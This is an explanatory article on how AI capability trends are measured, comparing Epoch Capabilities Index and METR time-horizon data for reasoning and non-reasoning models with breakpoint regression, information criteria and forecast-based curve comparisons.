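# Separate benchmark trends for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models

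## Reasoning models and how capability trends are drawn

A capability trend is a line fitted through the benchmark scores of successive AI models, plotted by release date. Its slope is used to measure how fast the models are improving. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, analysts have often drawn separate lines for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and for language models that do not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and their test results, drew both lines using data from September 2026. On Epoch's combined index, its reasoning line rises 14 points a year and its non-reasoning line rises 6 points.

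Epoch's reasoning and non-reasoning lines cover different periods as well as different types of model. The non-reasoning line ends in February 2025, less than six months after the reasoning line begins, and from then on Epoch counts every new model as a reasoning model. Anything else that sped up AI progress in 2025 and 2026, such as bigger budgets, would also make the reasoning line steeper. The difference in slope could therefore be due to reasoning models, or it could mostly reflect the difference between the two periods. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, comes close to the causal reading when it puts reasoning models at the core of two years of capability gains.

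### What changed with o1-preview

When a user asks a language model to think step by step, it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and on many problems the answer improves. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces this technique to a paper from May 2022. The new part of o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was its training. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A non-reasoning model lacks that training or runs with its thinking mode off, though analysts differ on which models belong in each group.

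To train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, developers have it make several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a numerical answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts, and the working that led to them, more likely. People don't have to write the working themselves. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, only outlines the company's algorithm. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give more detail for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They report that it made 16 attempts at each question, and that its accuracy and the length of its responses rose together during training.

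Inference compute is the amount of calculation a model uses to produce an answer, and it grows with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model writes. Training compute is the amount used to create the model. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy improved with more of either. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the new training, solved 9.3% of the problems in a single attempt, while o1-preview solved 44.6% and the full o1 solved 74.4%.

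People had also used extra inference compute on older models, by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. With 64 samples per problem, this raised GPT-4o's score only to 13.4%, far below what o1-preview scored with a single attempt. According to the Stanford slides, such voting stops helping at fewer than 100 samples. This suggests that much of the gain came from training the model to make good use of a long answer, rather than from extra compute alone.

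Reasoning training relies on checkable answers, and most benchmarks also consist of questions with checkable answers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that reasoning models had brought a major advance, particularly in domains where answers are easy to verify. Benchmark scores may therefore rise faster than ability at work that is hard to mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the writing of reasoning tokens as correlated changes that occurred within the same few months, so the label "reasoning" on a chart refers to all of these changes together.

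### Putting different tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored as a percentage. Percentages are poor for tracking trends, partly because they don't separate models that score near the minimum or maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The usable range can also be narrower than 0% to 100%, because guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and errors in a benchmark can keep the highest possible score below 100%.

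Benchmarks also quickly stop being useful for comparing models. OpenAI chose AIME for o1 because recent models did so well on two earlier maths benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that the scores no longer distinguished them. Sixteen months later Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, removed a newer edition of AIME from its index and replaced two other tests. Although no model had got worse, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*.

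The usual remedy comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, and sets the chance of success at

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination $a$ sets how steep the curve is around that point, so when $a$ is high, a small difference in ability changes the chance of success a lot. Epoch's index applies the formula to whole benchmarks, with the percentage score in place of the chance of success.

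Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. WeirdML has a discrimination of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has 0.21. For a model of ability 150, the formula gives $\sigma(0.08 \times 4.6) = \sigma(0.37)$, or 59%, on WeirdML and $\sigma(0.21 \times 4.6) = \sigma(0.97)$, or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model of ability 140 would score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Raising ability from 140 to 150 therefore adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

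If the best available model gained exactly 10 points of ability every year, going from 125 to 165 in four years, the same formula would give expected ARC-AGI scores of 1%, 10%, 48%, 88% and 98%. Someone who saw only these percentages would think progress sped up sharply in the second year and slowed sharply in the fourth, even though ability rose at a constant rate. An apparent acceleration in one benchmark's raw scores therefore may not reflect an acceleration in ability.

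The formula assumes that scores run from 0 to 100%, so a test on which guessing earns points needs a correction first. For WeirdML, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing rate from the raw score and divided the result by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. On a four-option test with no faulty questions, a raw score of 62.5% would become 50%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

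Epoch computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in this way, combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. When Ho and colleagues developed the method, they had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, covering fewer than one in five of the possible pairings. The gaps are tolerable as long as enough models overlap, because two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third that shares benchmarks with each. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or compute figures, so any steady rise in the abilities over time is not built into the index.

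The scale is arbitrary. Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference $\theta - b$, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and shrinking the discriminations in proportion. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Ho and colleagues' raw scale, those models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one raw unit is worth about 24 ECI points, and o1's raw score of 2.28 converts to about 141. Epoch AI's table of September 2026 lists o1 at 142.67. Small changes like this are normal because Epoch refits all the parameters together as new results come in, and it has also changed the fitting method since 2025.

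Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that absolute scores and slopes mean nothing by themselves. A slope of 14 points a year is therefore not very informative alone, but the ratio between slopes of 14 and 6 would be the same whichever anchors were used to set the scale. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The index combines abilities that do not always improve together into one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If reasoning training helps with some subjects more than others, the mix of benchmarks in the index will affect the slope of the trend.

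### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the clock. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a skilled human anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve for each model:

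$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve has the same form as in item response theory, but difficulty is measured by human working time instead of being estimated from the models' scores. The horizon does not measure how long a model can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

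The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, an increase by a factor of 3,300. METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic scale because the early models would all appear close to zero on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same height and a straight line means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to models from 2019 onwards and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, which is slightly more than tripling each year. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, and a gain of 6 points a year means it doubles about every ten.

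The time horizon also has a ceiling. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit on its ability.

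### From scores to a line

Once every model has a score, analysts commonly keep only the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher at release than every earlier model in the group under study. Which models qualify therefore depends on the group. GPT-4.5, with an ECI of 137.63, is a frontier model among non-reasoning models but not among all models, because o1 had reached 142.67 ten weeks before.

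The analyst then regresses score on release date. For models with dates $t_i$ and scores $y_i$, the least-squares line $y = c + mt$ is the one that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope and intercept are

$$m = \frac{\sum (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}, \qquad c = \bar y - m\bar t$$

where the bars denote averages. With dates in years, $m$ is the rate of progress in points a year and $c$ is the height of the line at year zero.

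A new kind of model can cause a level shift in such a series, where scores jump once and then climb at the old rate, or a slope change, where they climb at a new rate from then on. In the invented series below, a new kind of model appears after year 2.

| Year | Level shift of 10 points | Slope change from 6 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 106 |
| 2 | 112 | 112 |
| 3 | 128 | 126 |
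| 4 | 134 | 140 |
| 5 | 140 | 154 |

In year 3 the two cases look almost alike, with the level shift slightly ahead, and they can be told apart only with results from later models. The difference matters for any forecast because a level shift happens once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead. By year 5 the gap between the columns is 14 points.

A single line fitted to all six points of the level-shift column has a slope of 150 / 17.5, or about 8.6 points a year, even though the scores rose by 6 in every year but one. The slope is too steep because the line spreads the jump over the whole period. Fitting separate lines to years 0–2 and years 3–5 gives a slope of 6 on both sides, with the later line 10 points higher. Epoch AI's two-line model works like this and allows both a jump and a change of slope. Real scores are noisier, and with few models on either side of the change, it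 is easy to mistake part of a jump for a change of slope, or the reverse.

Neither quantity is the same as algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Researchers often express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a new method. A model can score higher on the ECI because its developer found a better method, used more training compute, or let the model write longer answers, and the slope of a line through the scores combines these effects.

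## Dating the change: one trend line with a break in 2024

An analyst can look for a change in the pace of AI progress without deciding which models count as reasoning models. The analyst fits one line through all the frontier scores, lets it bend once, and finds the date where the bend fits best. If reasoning models sped up progress, that date should fall near September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it falls five months earlier, on 8 April 2024.

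### How Epoch AI found the break

The April date comes from Epoch AI's analysis of scores up to December 2025. The index normally leaves out models from before 2023, because they have few benchmark results. For this analysis Epoch went back to December 2021 and accepted early models with as few as three results, which gave it 149 models. It then kept only the frontier models, which left 17. Picking them out of Epoch's table gives this list (the scores differ slightly from those in later editions of the index):

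| Release date | Frontier model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher | 104.03 |
| 13 Dec 2021 | GLaM | 109.02 |
| 28 Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 109.97 |
| 15 Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.62 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.80 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.57 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.25 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.33 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.32 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.43 |
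| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.28 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.03 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 146.76 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.75 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 |

OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, and it scored about a point higher, so it takes the place on the frontier.

Epoch's method, breakpoint regression, fits a line of the form

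$$y = c + m\,t + d\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

where $t$ is the release date and $\tau$ is the breakpoint. Before $\tau$ the last term is zero and the line rises at $m$ points a year. After $\tau$ it rises at $m + d$. The two segments always meet at $\tau$, so the line can bend but can't jump.

For any given $\tau$, ordinary least squares finds the best $c$, $m$ and $d$. To choose $\tau$, Epoch AI fitted the line for each of 5,000 dates and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. It left out the first and last tenth of the range so that a few models at either end could not produce a break by themselves. The best-fitting line rises 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch rounds this to a 90% acceleration.

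### Whether the bend is worth the extra parameters

A line that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the fitting procedure can set the bend to zero. A smaller error is therefore no evidence of a break by itself. Statisticians deal with this by adding a penalty for every quantity that a fit adjusts. Two common versions are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

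$$\text{AIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k \ln n$$

RSS is the sum of squared errors, $n$ is the number of points and $k$ is the number of adjustable quantities. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. A straight line has two adjustable quantities, its height and slope. The bent line has four, because it adds a second slope and the date of the bend. With 17 points, each additional quantity adds a penalty of 2 to the AIC and 2.8 to the BIC.

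Epoch AI reports these values:

| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one break | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Refitting both lines to the 17 scores above shows that the bend cuts the sum of squared errors from 237 to 138, which lowers the first term of both formulas by 9.2. The penalty for two more quantities adds 4.0 to the AIC and 5.7 to the BIC, so the bent line is still better by 5.2 on the AIC and 3.5 on the BIC.

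A difference of $\Delta$ in AIC or BIC converts into an evidence ratio of $e^{\Delta/2}$. The ratio in favour of the break is 13.5 using the AIC and 5.7 using the BIC. The BIC ratio approximates a Bayes factor, which is the factor by which the data should change someone's odds. Someone who had thought a straight line four times as likely as a line with a break would end up slightly favouring the break, at odds of 1.4 to 1.

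The evidence for a break is moderate. AIC penalizes complicated fits too little when there are few points. The standard correction for small samples adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$, which reduces the ratio of 13.5 to about 4. AIC and BIC also treat the points as independent, although each frontier score has to be higher than the last. Epoch AI resampled the frontier 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. These tests compare the bent line only with a straight one, and Epoch left smoothly accelerating curves to later work.

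### A break before the first reasoning model

To see how precisely the data determine the break, Epoch AI used a bootstrap. It drew new datasets at random from its own, with replacement, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all. It found the frontier again in each dataset and refitted the bent line. The middle 90% of the results covered these ranges:

| | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
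|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The range for the date of the break ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-preview. Taken at face value, this makes it unlikely that reasoning models started the acceleration. The non-reasoning models GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are already on the faster segment. Epoch says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

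But the date is less certain than the range suggests. Forcing the bend to 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview was released, gives slopes of 9.1 and 16.8 points a year for the same 17 scores. The sum of squared errors is then 159, only 15% higher than for the best-fitting date, in April, whereas a straight line's is 71% higher. And if scores jumped in September, a continuous line would have to steepen earlier to reach the higher scores.

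Progress before the break was also uneven. In the fifteen months before GPT-4, the best score rose by almost 22 points, or 17 points a year, which is faster than the rate after the break. GPT-4 scored 125.80 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best score was still only 127.25. The "old pace" of 8.3 points a year averages these two periods, so April 2024 looks as much like the end of a pause as the start of a new pace.

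The early scores are rough, so this pattern could be partly noise. Epoch AI's confidence interval is 82 to 110 for Gopher and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. Epoch says its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023. But without those models, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are on the frontier before the break, so nearly all the evidence about the earlier pace comes from the flat year between them.

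### The same search in METR's time horizons

Epoch AI also looked for a break in METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. This is less than half the speed-up on the ECI, and it comes a month after the release of o1-preview, while the ECI break comes five months before it.

An independent analyst on an online forum repeated the search of METR's data, using the record-setting models, and got a date about six months away from the first. The analyst fitted straight and bent lines to the logarithm of the time horizon, then removed a random fifth of the models and refitted, a few thousand times. The median break date was in late April 2024. A quarter of the dates fell before late February 2024, and 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier, but almost none fell after mid-May 2024.

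The sharp cut-off in May probably reflects a single model, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Epoch AI's table of METR results, it has a time horizon of 18.7 minutes, compared with 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo, released ten weeks earlier in April 2024. A continuous line has to turn upwards before June to pass anywhere near 18.7 minutes.

The analyst considered three explanations for the change. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came too early to explain it, since OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT in 2022. A secret technique seemed unlikely, because anything strong enough to change the trend permanently would have become common knowledge. Chain-of-thought training fitted better, but the trend had turned months before o1-preview, and several models without such training were already on the faster line. The analyst then drew a second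 chart with one line for chain-of-thought models and another for the rest, including models that had set no record. This chart seemed good evidence that chain of thought was responsible. But the analyst acknowledged that developers might have begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers at the same time.

One reader who had worked extensively with this kind of regression warned that the estimated location of a breakpoint is often unstable, particularly when the slopes before and after it are similar, so it is risky to explain a change by what happened on a particular date. Another thought the BIC's penalty for extra parameters was arbitrary and preferred to state prior odds openly and update them on the data.

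The most important objection for reasoning models is that developers may have used reinforcement learning with checkable answers before they trained models to write long chains of thought. Some people suspected this at the time because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software engineering. If they were right, sorting models by chain of thought puts some early models that benefited from this training on the non-reasoning trend line. The break in spring 2024 would then be real and share a cause with reasoning models, but reasoning models would not have started it.

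METR's figures for autumn 2024 give this idea some support. The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, did not write out long reasoning before answering. In Epoch AI's table, which uses METR's older set of tasks, it has a time horizon of 29.6 minutes, compared with 22.2 minutes for o1-preview, the first reasoning model, released six weeks earlier. The confidence intervals, 14 to 59 minutes and 12 to 41 minutes, overlap so much that the true order could be the reverse, but o1-preview had no clear lead on these tasks.

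How fast the non-reasoning models were improving is harder to say, because a calculation with two endpoints can show an acceleration or none at all, depending on which earlier model it starts from. Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes. Measuring from that model to the October Sonnet gives a doubling time of about 107 days, which would be far faster than METR's long-run trend. However, Claude 3 Opus was not the best model of its time on METR's tasks. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had reached 8.6 minutes, and starting from it gives 196 days, the same as the long-run trend. Starting from the original GPT-4 gives 239 days.

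### METR's doubling times

METR suspected a change early on. Its paper of March 2025, by Kwa and colleagues, noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trends again. The brackets show confidence intervals where METR gave them:

| Models included | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
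|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These periods overlap, so the first and last rows are not rates from before and after the change. In Epoch AI's table, the time horizon rises from 0.15 minutes for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 8.6 minutes for GPT-4 in November 2023, which gives a rough earlier rate of one doubling every 215 days. That is about half as fast as METR's rate since 2024 on the same tasks. METR started its last row at the beginning of a calendar year, not at an estimated break. Time horizons had been flat for some months by then, and a line that starts at the end of a flat stretch tends to be steep.

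The choice of tasks also affects the slope. The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter with the newer tasks, because METR's estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It has also measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, which should take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

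Errors in the human times would affect individual time horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. Counting the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This is because multiplying every time horizon by the same factor moves the line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. For example, if the people METR timed on hard tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easy ones, the long tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

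Estimates for single models are too noisy to show a new break soon after it happens. METR (2026), a note by a METR researcher, stresses that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes came with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The fitted curve can also match the results poorly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. METR still put its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes, because the model's failure on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. For similar reasons, Lee could not tell in April 2026 whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

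Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data the same month. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the review found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline for that comparison is therefore the faster period that followed the 2024 break.

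### Whether the ECI and METR share a flaw

The ECI and METR's time horizons agree well on the size of the change. At Epoch's rough rate of five ECI points per doubling, 8.3 and 15.5 points a year correspond to doubling times of 219 and 118 days, compared with 215 and 109 days on METR's older tasks. This would be good corroboration if the two measures were independent, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a shared error could make both bend in 2024.

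Lewis argues that new benchmarks may have shifted what the ECI measures towards reasoning models' strengths. Around the time these models appeared, researchers published many new benchmarks, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are particularly good at. Adding such tests to the index makes the newer models' scores rise faster than their ability across a fixed mix of subjects. If this happened, Lewis expects the newer benchmarks to have higher discriminations, and he found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. As he would also expect, WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, shows no acceleration in 2024.

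METR's suite has a similar join. About a quarter of it is very short tasks, each a single step of software work, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another collection. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten in a row rises from 35% to 60%, so the same improvement adds 5 percentage points on the short tasks and 25 on the long ones. METR fits one curve across both, so steady progress could look slow while models master the short tasks and fast once they move on to the long ones. Lewis finds that the trend turns upwards when models are solving about a quarter of all the tasks, which is close to the join.

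Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks could be more discriminating, in which case the index would handle them correctly and the acceleration would be real. Older benchmarks might also have low discriminations because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) removes a related worry, that the acceleration comes from how difficulty varies with task length, but leaves the previous one open. This statistical study estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems and compared this with the time it takes people. Difficulty generally rises with human time, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold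 increase. On METR's older tasks, the best models went from 5 minutes to 30 between March 2023 and October 2024, which is why the flat stretch might seem to explain the acceleration.

The flat stretch probably explains little of the change. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published time horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996). METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and because it fits that line to the whole suite, the flat stretch has little influence on its estimates. But Nguyen and Fithian gave every task the same discrimination, so their analysis does not address Lewis's objection that discrimination differs between short and long tasks.

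One possible test is to recompute the ECI using only the older benchmarks and see whether the bend disappears. Lewis did not try this because removing so much data would make the index noisier and could hide a real acceleration too.

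## Comparing eight curves: Epoch's April 2026 report

Epoch's December 2025 analysis compared a line with one break against a straight line and left smoothly accelerating curves for later. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry tested these in April 2026, in Epoch AI's report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* They fitted eight curves to four measures of progress and ranked them by how well they predicted models released after the period used for fitting. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. On the fourth, a single straight line did best.

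### The four measures

Two of the measures are the ECI and METR's time horizon on its newer tasks. Epoch extended the ECI series back to March 2022 by adding GPT-3.5, and it used the natural logarithm of the time horizon.

Epoch built the other two itself with item response theory. Its maths index combines the hardest level of MATH, all the tiers of FrontierMath, a mock version of AIME and results from MathArena, which tests models on maths competitions. The ECI uses one percentage per benchmark, but here Epoch used the result on every question, so each question has its own difficulty and discrimination. If all the weaker models miss a question and all the stronger ones solve it, the fit keeps improving as that question's discrimination increases, so the estimate can grow without limit. Epoch therefore penalised extreme values, and set the penalty so that 95% of the discriminations fell within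 a factor of ten of the median.

The last index comes from version 2 of WeirdML. *WeirdML Benchmark* describes its tasks as unusual machine-learning problems. The model must understand a new dataset and write code that trains a suitable system on it. It can then improve the code over five rounds, using the program's output and the accuracy on the test data.

The ECI includes WeirdML and several maths benchmarks, so its agreement with the maths index is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests.

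### Why frequent releases can look like fast progress

Epoch prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

- frontier models only, each at its release date
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a better model appears
- a daily series that joins successive frontier models with straight lines

The daily series joins the models to keep changes in release frequency from distorting the trend. Suppose the best model a company could build improves by 12 points a year. If the company releases one model a year, the best available score stays flat for twelve months and then jumps by 12 points, so it is on average 6 points behind the best model the company could build. With monthly releases, it is on average half a point behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the best available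 score by an average of 5.5 points, and the chart steepens during the switch even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. Joining the releases with straight lines gives the same line for both schedules.

Release frequency also affects a fit that uses only release dates. Least squares gives every model the same weight, so a half-year with six records counts three times as much as a half-year with two, whereas both periods count equally in a daily series.

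But joining the models makes the value for a day between two releases depend on the later release. On 1 August 2024, halfway between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, the interpolated ECI is 133.3, although no model in the index had yet scored above 130. A curve fitted to data up to that day would already reflect half the jump to the first reasoning model. Epoch doesn't say whether it redid the interpolation for each training period to prevent this. Its broad conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data, including the three that don't join releases with straight lines.

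### The eight curves

Epoch ordered the curves roughly from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. In the formulas, $t$ is the number of years since the first model in the series, and the other quantities are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Constant rate within each group, with a possible jump between them |
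| Piecewise line | Straight line, or a line with a break | Rate changes at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rate rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rate rises, faster for larger $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
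| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Score becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

The hyperbola represents the idea of a technological singularity. With $b = 10$ and $t_0 = 5$, the score is 2 points above $a$ at the start, 10 points above it after four years, 20 after four and a half, and 100 after 4.9. On METR's data, the formulas describe the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

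Epoch constrained the smooth curves so that they could steepen but not flatten. Only the piecewise line and the reasoning split can fit a slowdown, so the comparison tests for acceleration but is poorly suited to detecting a plateau. Epoch says the piecewise line has at most one break, chosen by BIC, but also reports giving the software a range of zero to five candidate breakpoints.

### Ranking curves by their forecasts

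A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast badly. The AIC and BIC address this by penalizing a curve for each adjustable parameter, while Epoch's April report uses expanding-window cross-validation. The analyst hides the later models, fits each curve to the earlier ones, and measures how far its predictions are from the hidden scores. The analyst then adds the next model to the training data and repeats the process until the data run out.

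The ECI frontier gives a small example. The scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, apart from GPT-3.5's, which comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Start with the six frontier models from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The best straight line through them rises 4.2 points a year. Extended over the next six months, it predicts 130.2 for o1-mini and 131.3 for o1. They actually scored 136.6 and 142.7, so the errors are 6.5 and 11.4 points. Epoch's summary of such errors is the root mean square:

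$$\sqrt{\frac{6.5^2 + 11.4^2}{2}} \approx 9.3$$

Squaring the error gives large misses extra weight. Next, adding o1-mini to the training data steepens the line to 5.3 points a year, and the new line is used to predict o1's score. Epoch's full test ranks curves by their average error over all the windows.

Epoch calculated errors for the next model and for everything released within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main period before seeing the results, so that it couldn't pick whichever period suited a favoured curve. Six months is long enough for a real forecast and still leaves a reasonable number of windows. For data with one point per release, Epoch calculated the errors both per model and per day. That makes six rankings for each measure, or 24 in all.

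A single unusual model may determine which curve ranks first, so Epoch also tested how stable each ranking was. It dropped one model at a time and checked whether another curve then had a smaller error than the overall winner. If this happened in at least 5% of cases, Epoch put the other curve in the "best-performing" set. For the daily series, it dropped blocks of 10% of the data, because consecutive days are nearly identical and removing just one would change nothing.

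The threshold is easy to reach with so few models. In a series of 17, a single deletion that changes the order makes up 6% of the cases. Epoch describes the procedure as approximate and not a formal statistical test. If a curve is in the set, the data don't clearly separate it from the winner.

### What Epoch found

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index had sped up, compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Across the three, the model with separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose about two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models.

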